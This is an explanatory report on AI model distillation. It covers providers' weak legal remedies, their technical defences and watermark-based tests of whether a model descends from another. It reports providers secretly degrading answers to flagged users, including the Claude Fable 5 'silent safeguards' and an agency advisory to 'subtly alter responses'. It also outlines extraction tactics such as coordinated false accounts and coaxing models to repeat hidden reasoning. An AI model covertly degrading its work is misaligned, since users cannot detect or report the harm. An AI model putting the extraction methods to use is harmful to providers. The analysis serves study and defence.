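If a customer passes a model's output to a company that trains its own model on it, the developer could sue the customer for breach of contract, but only if the terms forbid what the customer did. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to resell access to their accounts or trade API keys, but it gives them ownership of the output and doesn't expressly ban passing it on. Anthropic's ban on helping others to compete would cover the customer if they knew what the company was planning. The customer may also be a student with no money. To hold the company liable, the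 developer would have to show that it acted in concert with the customer or induced the breach. That is plausible if the company ordered answers from a reseller, but much less so if it found them on a public website, as Gudibande and colleagues found theirs on ShareGPT.

Courts have sometimes enforced conditions placed on an object or a piece of software against whoever acquires it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a provider could attach such conditions to a model's answers, because the provider disclaims ownership of them and there is probably no property for the conditions to attach to.

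Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 was distilled from Claude, then Inkling was indirectly distilled from Claude too, though Thinking Machines would never have needed an Anthropic account. Variant expects American providers to turn their attention to such indirectly distilled models because the developers can be sued in American courts, but thinks the providers' legal claims would be weak.

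Even when suing a direct customer, a provider has to prove how much it lost from the breach. OpenAI's agreement lets it claim lost profits when a customer breaks the ban on competing models, but caps the customer's total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which would include most deliberate distillation, but a customer that misread the word "compete" in good faith might owe no more than a year's fees.

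### Why copyright helps so little

Copyright binds even people who never agreed to a provider's terms, but in the US it protects only works by human authors. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person, and that a prompt alone will often not be enough. If anyone owns a chatbot's answer, it is more likely the customer than the provider.

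Providers have mostly assigned any rights they have in model output to their customers. OpenAI does this, and so does Anthropic, on condition that the customer complies with its terms. A distiller that broke Anthropic's terms might therefore never have received the rights, but that helps Anthropic only if the rights exist.

A provider might instead claim copyright in its model's parameters. A distiller with an API account never copies the parameters, so the provider would have to argue that the model's answers are adaptations of them, as a film is an adaptation of a novel. It would also have to show that copyright covers the parameters, which are set by an automated process and work more like a procedure than a piece of writing. Copyright does not cover procedures. A claim based on the training data would also be difficult, because most of the data belongs to other people and the provider's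 selection of it is protected only if it was creative.

Providers have some legal arguments in their favour. Variant cites scholarship arguing that a person who programs and trains a machine can sometimes claim authorship of what it produces. Providers could also cite *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, in which a federal court ruled in 2025 that a startup could not rely on fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying, after it used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. But people wrote those summaries, and the judge limited the ruling to AI that does not generate new content. Anthropic has also relied on fair use to defend its own training on books, so it would be awkward for the company to argue for a narrow version of the exception.

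Weak copyright is a more basic problem for open-weight licences. An ordinary open-source licence works because copying the software without complying infringes copyright, even if the person copying it never agreed to the licence. If a model's parameters are not protected by copyright, the developer cannot sue for infringement. People regularly upload copies of open models with the licence changed or missing, and whoever downloads one may not have agreed to any terms. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama in 2023 but eventually gave up, as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. So although the Gemma and OpenRAIL conditions appear to bind everyone who receives the model, each new recipient is probably bound only if the previous one passed the terms on.

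### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Weak copyright arguably weakens the contract too. In the United States, contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "pre-empts", state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Pre-emption can apply even to material without copyright, because Congress left things like facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a private contract could otherwise restrict that use.

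Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim over copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a contract claim survives because, unlike a copyright claim, it requires an agreement between the parties. Many courts still follow that decision. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was in substance an attempt to control copying.

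Henderson and Lemley think this is almost exactly what happens in distillation. The resemblance is close, but Google displayed the copied text to the public, while a distiller uses the answers to train a model and may never show them to anyone.

A 2024 California decision may threaten providers more. X, the social media company, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts, and Judge William Alsup held that copyright law displaced X's claims. X did not own its users' posts, and Alsup objected that it was using standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to build a private copyright system. AI providers also use standard terms and disclaim ownership of the text they want to control. Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on competing models are the terms most likely to be unenforceable, while bans on harmful uses such as fraud have a better chance because they protect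 the public from something other than copying. If they are right, the use restrictions in the Gemma and OpenRAIL licences are more likely to be enforceable than OpenAI's rule against competitors, at least against people who accepted them.

Variant builds on their analysis but favours the providers somewhat more. It notes that courts have usually let contract claims survive the first kind of pre-emption argument, and that the best-known defeats involved free public websites. API customers pay for the service. Alsup also distinguished contracts negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so a provider could strengthen its position by selling its best models only under individual agreements. This reading of the cases seems reasonable, but individual agreements would not help with the thousands of small accounts that the alleged Chinese campaigns used.

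When Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic itself argued for pre-emption, saying that copyright law governed the claims. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected the argument for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the case, and sent the case back to a California state court, where Anthropic has raised the argument again. If Anthropic wins on this argument, future distillers of Claude would have a useful precedent against Anthropic's own terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect that considerations like this explain why AI companies, which depend on collecting other people's data, have been slow to enforce their terms.

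### Trade secrets and computer misuse

The remaining claims depend mainly on how the distiller got the answers.

Trade-secret law allows anyone to study a product they acquired fairly and work out how it was made, but it forbids "improper means". The federal statute defines these to include misrepresentation, so using false accounts could qualify. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

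A trade secret claim against a distiller is difficult because the provider must identify the secret that was taken. A provider's parameters and training methods are secret, but a distiller sees only answers, which the provider sells to every customer. According to Variant, no court has accepted that answers collected in bulk can be treated as equivalent to the secrets used to produce them. Hidden reasoning traces, which Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly recovered, seem a more promising basis for a claim because providers deliberately withhold them, but no court has ruled on that theory either.

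The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law, punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate it merely by using their authorised access for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains another model on a model's answers is very unlikely to be liable under the Act, even if the terms of use forbid this. Henderson and Lemley also reject the idea that using prompts to get past a model's refusals counts as hacking.

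They are more pessimistic about the statute than Variant, mostly because they consider a user who breaks the terms, while Variant considers a distiller that the provider has already banned and that comes back under a false name. Some courts have treated such a return as unauthorised access. The campaigns that Anthropic describes fit Variant's case better. Even so, a civil claim requires at least $5,000 in losses, and some courts count only harm to the computer systems, not the value of what the intruder took. In those courts, a provider that can prove thousands of false accounts might still lose.

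Two other claims seem weaker. A provider could sue for interference with its servers, but it would have to show that the queries impaired them, and the servers exist to answer queries. It could also invoke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks, but the lock has to protect a copyrighted work, so the provider would face the earlier problem again.

### Has anyone sued?

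When Henderson and Lemley published in 2025, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use. Developers had done little more than suspend accounts. Variant's analysis, from August 2026 or later, still treats a suit over distillation as hypothetical. Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba in June, like its February complaints, was about a breach of its terms. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work* observed that Anthropic had not accused Alibaba of anything definitively illegal.

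The lack of reported cases is slightly less informative than it looks, because OpenAI's business agreement requires private arbitration for most disputes. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop someone abusing its service, but there is no sign that it has done so over distillation.

The closest pending case may be *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, alleges that a competitor used false professional credentials to extract its system prompts, the hidden instructions that steer its product. A ruling for OpenEvidence would support the idea that querying a model under a false identity is an improper way to learn its secrets, but it would not settle whether the model's ordinary answers are secrets.

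A simpler reason for the silence is that the best claims are against the defendants who are hardest to collect from. A Chinese company that used false identities after repeated bans has probably broken its contract and perhaps violated the computer-misuse statute. Anthropic could plausibly win a judgment against it in California and collect nothing. An American startup has assets a court can seize, but the case against it would be much less certain if it bought its answers openly or distilled a Chinese open-weight model.

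Some legislators want to back the terms with public law. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, defines model extraction largely in terms of breaching them. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to this definition, because terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. The history of the Llama and Gemma licences supports this objection. If public law had adopted those clauses, a decision by Meta or Google would have changed what the law prohibited.

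### The competition-law objection

Henderson and Lemley also object that providers trained on other people's text and now forbid others to train on their models' output, and think competition law may partly support this objection. A company is generally free to refuse to deal with a rival, but selling to everyone on condition that no buyer competes is more suspect, because the buyer gives something up in return for access.

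An antitrust challenge to a ban on distillation would have some precedent in *Crowder v. LinkedIn*. The plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave API access only to companies that promised not to build competing products, and in 2024 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed. The judge also remarked that the actual agreements might not contain such an explicit promise, and no court has ruled on whether they were unlawful. A distiller making the same argument would have to prove harm to competition across the market, not just to itself. Variant notes that this would be hard to prove against one provider among many when open-weight alternatives can be easily downloaded.

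The providers answer that distillers are free-riding. In its February post, Anthropic complained that competitors could acquire another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. If rivals could copy each new model within months, the company that paid for the original would have less reason to build the next one. A rival is also still free to train a model on other data.

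Both arguments are stronger the more distillation matters. If newcomers cannot catch up without it, the clauses protect incumbents, but the free-riding is also substantial. If losing access would barely slow a competent developer, as the Zyphra researcher argued, the clauses exclude hardly anyone and providers lose less than they claim. Distillation's importance probably lies between these extremes, which makes a ban on near-copies easier to defend than one that also covers a hospital's note-summarising model.

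The clauses probably have most effect on companies that obey them. A cautious American startup may avoid training on Claude's answers even if a court would never enforce the ban, while a developer that buys stolen API keys will train on them anyway. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes declaring problematic terms void and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Penalties could stop unenforceable bans from deterring cautious companies better than waiting for a test case, since a company loses little by keeping a clause that nobody challenges.

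Competition law also complicates the providers' response. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that they have shared relatively little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. It argues that a narrow exchange about fraudulent accounts and extraction techniques would probably be lawful, and asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm this. In 2014 the two agencies gave similar reassurance about sharing information on cybersecurity threats.

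## Can a provider stop distillation while it is happening?

Since lawsuits look unpromising, providers mostly rely on technical defences. They look for distillers among their customers, block or ban them, and hide the parts of a model's output most useful for training. These measures seem to make unauthorised distillation slower and more expensive, and people close to two Chinese companies say the measures have delayed work there. But no provider has shown that it can stop a determined distiller from collecting a useful amount of data.

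### What a provider can see

A single request from a distiller usually looks like anybody else's. Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to ones it saw many times, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst whose insights are "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Plenty of ordinary businesses might write that. A provider can recognize a distiller when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

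The traffic from a single account can also look like ordinary use. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators in June averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer using a coding assistant could easily exceed.

A provider therefore has to link accounts using records of payment methods, internet addresses, request metadata and traffic timing, which outsiders never see. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds signs of shared or resold access, including heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a whole company. None of these is conclusive. For example, a startup that has just launched a product may also hit its limit on the first day.

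Repeated prompts are a weaker clue when a distiller relays its own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, because those requests are ordinary use and vary just as much. A campaign split between several providers and cloud platforms may also look small to each of them, which is why the agencies want these companies to compare records.

A provider can detect a campaign while it is running and still detect it late. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before it ended, but the campaign still totalled over 13 million exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a recently identified effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators may have had weeks to work. OpenAI linked them to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns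 to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic now reacts faster in at least some cases. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

### Checking who the customer is

In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks make false accounts harder to set up, but they don't prevent the use of a stolen API key, because the key's real owner has already passed them.

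Anthropic also uses account age as a rough guide to risk. It applied some new restrictions only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. This spares established customers some disruption, but presumably makes older accounts more valuable to resellers. Anthropic dropped the distinction for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the restrictions on those models apply to everyone.

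### Classifiers and the cost of trying

A classifier is an automated system that estimates whether a request or answer belongs to a forbidden category. According to 许, Anthropic's latest distillation classifier works in two stages and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That is close to the standard of the company's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce a lot of mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 from distillers and about 1,000 from innocent customers, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If distillers send one request in 100, only about a tenth of its flags are wrong. The real proportion of requests that come from distillers is not public. A provider can make fewer mistakes by combining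 the classifier's result with what it knows about the account, but these error rates are a good reason not to treat a single flag as proof.

Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged customers for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The unnamed company that sent Claude over 12,000 test requests would now pay only about $1,200, even if every request were blocked and charged at ten cents. The limits and bans probably deter more than the charge does. Anthropic acknowledges that innocent customers also pay the charge when the classifier makes a mistake.

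### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want Claude's reasoning more than its final answers. Anthropic tested how much they lose if they get only summaries of that reasoning by training student models on traces from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second student did substantially worse but still solved almost nine-tenths as many tasks as the first. *The Distillation Game* found the same pattern with a much smaller student.

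Hiding the trace is difficult because Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. With each new request, a developer's software sends back the conversation so far, including that reasoning in an encrypted form that Claude can read but the customer can't. A distiller can therefore obtain the reasoning without breaking the encryption if it can get the model to repeat it. OpenAI says that the operators in its case manipulated interactions with its models, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

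Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change meant to prevent this. The API now checks that each encrypted block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API discard the reasoning and continue. The check covers all accounts on the two 5.2 models and new accounts on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On some of these models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or an account linked to it, can reuse it. This makes it harder for distillers to move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban. Researchers have found gaps in hidden-reasoning protections, and Anthropic calls the technique this check addresses "publicly documented".

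Many honest developers edit earlier turns to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the available tools. They now have to adapt their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use significantly more tokens. People who use Anthropic's own applications don't need to change anything, which gives those products a small advantage over rivals that other companies build on the API.

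Hiding the teacher's reasoning also does little to protect against a distiller that uses the teacher as a grader, as Hong and colleagues did, because the student then learns from the grades.

### Sending suspects to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged as distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of simply refusing them. It told users when this happened. It did the same for flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

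The switch still gives an innocent customer a usable answer, but it gives a distiller one too. Opus was Anthropic's top tier until the Mythos class arrived, and the students in Anthropic's own test learned from Opus 4.8's traces. The switch keeps Fable's newest abilities from a distiller, who can still train a student on a strong model's answers.

### Answers that teach less

A provider could instead give a suspected distiller answers that read normally but make poor training material. Savani and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Their method tilts the draw towards tokens that would harm a student:

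$$q(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $x$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $q(x)$ is the probability the teacher uses instead. $\Delta(x)$ estimates how much worse a student would become at some task after training on $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this estimate gets. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the only two candidate tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, so the teacher is now slightly more likely to choose the token that does more damage to the student.

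The provider doesn't have the distiller's model, so it estimates $\Delta$ with a small stand-in of its own:

$$\Delta(x) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x) - \log p_{\theta}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

The stand-in has parameters $\theta$, and $g$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that increases its errors on the task fastest. The provider copies the stand-in and moves the copy's parameters a small step $\epsilon$ along $g$. If the copy assigns a token a higher probability than the stand-in does, training a student on that token should move the student's parameters in the same direction and increase its errors.

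Students trained on the altered traces did considerably worse at mathematics than students trained on ordinary traces from a similarly accurate teacher. But raising $\lambda$ worsens the answers that customers pay for, because the teacher picks more tokens to which it assigns lower probability. A setting low enough to preserve most of the teacher's accuracy gives less protection.

The method suits a provider that shows customers its model's full reasoning, since the provider can spoil the reasoning and leave the final answer mostly intact. A provider that already hides the reasoning has only the answer left to alter, which is where errors matter most to customers. The stand-in may also be a poor guide to a student with a different base model or a different training method. (Some other alterations don't try to hinder the student at all, only to leave a watermark that a later test might find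 in it.)

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's launch gave an early indication of how customers react to secretly worse answers. Anthropic had built hidden restrictions into the model, and accounts differ on what these covered. WinBuzzer says the restrictions altered answers to suspected distillation requests.

However, the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, says the hidden safeguards covered "frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the relevant section, which expressly contrasts them with the visible safeguards for distillation. Even the Anthropic statement that WinBuzzer quotes refers to frontier LLM development. So the hidden safeguards restricted help with building rival models by any method, while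 Anthropic openly sent requests it classified as distillation to Opus 4.8. Some requests could have fit either category, such as a company asking Fable to write its distillation pipeline.

For the hidden category, Fable 5 answered the request itself, but less well. The card lists three ways of making the answers worse: changing the prompt, adding a "steering vector" to adjust the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

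Researchers objected almost immediately. The policy writer Dean Ball said that the practice could silently damage all sorts of work and might interest antitrust enforcers. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes what seems the best practical objection, that customers can't report mistakes they can't see, so the provider loses both the information and much of the incentive to fix them. AI safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, could not tell whether they were affected and hesitated to use the model. The harm was likely to spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone doing similar work had reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

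The same essay also gives the case for secrecy. Attackers can learn which attempts failed from a notice that a safeguard was triggered, and automated attacks depend on that kind of feedback. The argument has some merit, but it applies at least as well to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose to show a notice.

On 11 June Anthropic apologised for "the wrong trade-off" and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. It warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around and may produce more false positives while it tunes them. One reader of the essay soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

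### Secret alteration as official advice

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation so that distillers gain less from it. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that this is for "high-confidence" malicious requests and that the user would not know. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that providers would inform legitimate researchers, but objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would still get worse answers with no way to find out.

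Secret alteration does have an advantage over a ban. A banned distiller just opens another account, while one that suspects its data has to check everything it collects, and wastes computation training on any altered answers it misses. A provider would also make fewer mistakes if it altered answers only when it was highly confident that a customer was distilling, especially if it required evidence of linked accounts as well as suspicious prompts. The exception for researchers helps less than it seems to, because a provider that knew a customer was a legitimate researcher would have little reason to suspect them.

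The advisory also contains some evidence against its own recommendation, because it says that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If so, these companies are better able to notice altered answers than an ordinary customer flagged by mistake. Anthropic's October account of its defences, as 许 reports it, mainly describes access restrictions, blocking, limits and bans. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any provider has followed the agencies' advice.

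### Whether the defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more specifically, that they extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Extraction of ordinary answers may have fallen by less. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its count would fall if a distiller switched to a route it hadn't noticed.

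A 99% reduction may still leave enough exchanges to be useful for distillation. Cutting the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba by that much would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.

Evidence from the Chinese side comes from anonymous sources. In a Reuters report of 26 November (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026), two people said that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. New American limits on renting overseas computing could delay the model into 2027, but they took effect only on 19 November, so they probably explain little of the original delay. Constantin reports that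 a person familiar with Moonshot also told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work.

These statements are fairly credible because they come close to admitting the distillation that American companies allege. They are also some evidence against the Zyphra researcher's argument that losing access to American models would barely slow Chinese developers. But one source's "partly" could mean a delay of a week or of several months, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame its rivals' defences. Zhipu also released another model the same week, GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

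Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Anthropic had warned in October that distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies built similar defences. Those companies have a financial reason not to, since distillers are also paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of this traffic. If the substitute is an open-weight model, the distiller can run it on its own computers, which leaves the developer no traffic to monitor.

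## Can a finished model be shown to descend from another?

When no provider can monitor a distiller's traffic, the finished student model may be the only evidence. Researchers have built provenance tests that estimate from a model's behaviour whether its developer trained it on a particular teacher's outputs. The best of these work well in experiments where the developer does not try to hide the teacher. But a developer can defeat the most thoroughly studied test, without making the student less capable, by having another model reword the teacher's answers before training.

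### Names and phrases

A model's habits of phrasing are as ambiguous as evidence of its origin as its claim to be Claude, since it could have learned either from chatbot text on the web. Rawat and colleagues counted some of these habits in 200 answers to mathematics questions. Llama 3.3 used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of them. Many human teachers also write that phrase, and a distiller can suppress such habits by asking the teacher model for a different format.

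Measuring overall resemblance is more systematic but not much more reliable. Rawat and colleagues tried to pick each student's teacher out of four candidates by counting shared sequences of words. This worked for every student of Llama 3.3, for two of the six students of Qwen3-8B and for none of the six students of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned copy.

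Descent is much easier to prove when one model was built from another's parameters. Developers shuffle their training data, and a model retains the later examples slightly better than the earlier ones. A fine-tuned copy keeps this pattern, while an unrelated model should not show it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned copies of open models. In all but six cases, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated) was at most about one in 100 million. A distilled student was not trained on the teacher's data in that order, so a tester has to look for other evidence.

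### How a student inherits a watermark

A provider can plant a trace by watermarking its model's text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version in which a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The provider slightly raises the probability of every green token. The list changes with each new pair of tokens, so readers see no obvious pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. About half the tokens in ordinary text are green, and the share is noticeably higher in watermarked text.

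A student trained on this text learns a weaker form of the teacher's bias toward green tokens, in the form of thousands of slight preferences that only the key can explain. Tom Sander and colleagues showed this for language models in 2024 and called watermarked text "radioactive", a term that *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) traces to earlier work on images.

To test a student, the owner of the key gives it $n$ different contexts and records the share $g$ of its next tokens that are green. If the student has no connection with the key, the p-value is at most

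$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

With 10,000 contexts, a green share of 51% gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.14, while a share of 52% gives 0.0003. A tester who can collect enough text can therefore detect a very small bias.

Boosting all green tokens equally damages the teacher's answers, and much of the boost goes to tokens a student would rarely use anyway. Xu and colleagues reduce this waste with a variant of antidistillation sampling, the method that tilts a teacher's choice of tokens to harm a student. Their tilt instead aims to leave a mark:

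$$\Delta(x) = q(x)\,\bigl(G(x) - L\bigr)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that a small stand-in for the student gives token $x$, $G(x)$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $L$ is the total probability the stand-in gives to green tokens. Green tokens that a student is already likely to use get the biggest boost.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers to school word problems and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest setting, the student had a different base model from the stand-in, and the tester saw only the student's text. The test caught 55% of the marked students in that setting, compared with 24% for the ordinary green-list watermark. It had no false positives, but with only 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Marking also reduced the teacher's accuracy. It solved only 67% of the problems at this strength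 and around 80% at a weaker one. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers they send to suspected distillers, so a student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls.

### Watermarks that don't lower quality

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, use a watermark that avoids this cost. The key gives each candidate token $v$ a pseudo-random number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the provider writes the token with the largest value of

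$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's ordinary probability for the token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The formula gives about 0.31 and 0.41, so the provider writes the second token. Over many possible keys, each token would still win exactly as often as the model intended. But the tokens in the finished text have suspiciously high values of $R$, which the owner of the key can check. TextSeal alternates between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, human judges noticed no difference in quality.

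Sander and colleagues tested whether this watermark passes to a student by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,400 marked traces. The student's accuracy on school word problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, and the test for the watermark gave a p-value of about $10^{-110}$. This is very strong evidence that the student learned from marked traces, but the tester had the student's parameters and the exact traces used to train it. A provider investigating a rival would rarely have those traces.

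Providers are adopting text watermarks anyway, partly because European rules on marking AI-generated content encourage this. Google's Gemini uses one called SynthID, and Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

These watermarks work only while the provider's servers choose the tokens, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without one. In *WoE Wrote It?*, Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) instead train a preference for green tokens into a few parts of a mixture-of-experts model. After distillation into an ordinary student, their test still identified about 80% of cases at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. This could help against distillers that run the teacher themselves, provided the unmarked original stays secret.

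### Testing from text alone

Chang and colleagues designed a test that needs only the suspect's answers and works in five steps:

1. The tester puts about 1,900 questions to the suspect.
2. The teacher answers 512 other questions using its real key, and again using each of 999 decoy keys that it never used with customers.
3. For each set of answers, the tester calculates how the parameters of a small, unrelated "probe" model would move if somebody trained it on that text.
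4. The tester removes the directions of movement that are common in text from 43 unwatermarked models.
5. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank, so ranking first has a p-value of one in 1,000. Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 student models built from 24 base models, all distilled from the same teacher on mathematics. They compared it with the text-only test that Sander's group published in 2024.

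| Previous tokens that set the watermark | False-positive rate | Students caught by Chang and colleagues | Caught by the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1% | 86% | 52% |
| one | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| three | 1% | 65% | 7% |
| three | 0.1% | 45% | 1% |

The second pair of rows is probably more relevant to real products, since the TextSeal experiment used three tokens. Most of the students the test missed had failed to learn much mathematics, so the ones a regulator would care about are generally easier to catch. (Qwen3-8B in its base version was an exception. It learned well and often escaped.)

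The false-positive rates in the table are averages over many possible keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. Chang and colleagues tested each of their 1,000 keys on text from clean models, at a threshold that should produce 5% false positives. The typical key produced 4.3%, but the worst produced more than 23%. With only 129 samples of clean text per key, chance alone could push the worst key to about 13%. The rest of the excess suggests that some keys do have higher false-positive rates than others, so a provider would benefit from testing a key on clean models before adopting it.

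The provider also has to fix its key before the investigation. One of 1,000 keys always ranks first, so a provider that chose its key afterwards could incriminate any model it liked. A regulator could prevent this by holding a copy of the key from the day the provider starts using it. Computing would not be a serious obstacle, since preparing the test took around 450 hours on a single chip and checking each suspect model took less than two more.

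### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Most teachers of the past few years had no watermark, and Rawat and colleagues' method doesn't need one. It relies on an earlier version of the suspect, called the reference. The tester collects answers to public questions from each candidate teacher and measures how well the suspect and the reference predict them. The score for teacher $T_k$ on question $x_i$ is

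$$f = -\bigl(\ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)})\bigr)$$

Here $y_i^{(k)}$ is the teacher's answer, and $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the suspect's and the reference's average errors per token in predicting it. The score is high if the suspect predicts the answer much better than its earlier version did. The tester averages the scores over all the questions and picks the teacher with the highest average.

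Subtracting the reference's error matters because some teachers write more predictable text than others. Suppose the suspect's error is 0.8 on teacher A's answers and 0.6 on teacher B's, while the reference's errors are 1.1 and 0.7. B's answers are easier to predict, but the suspect improves on the reference by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, which suggests that A was the teacher.

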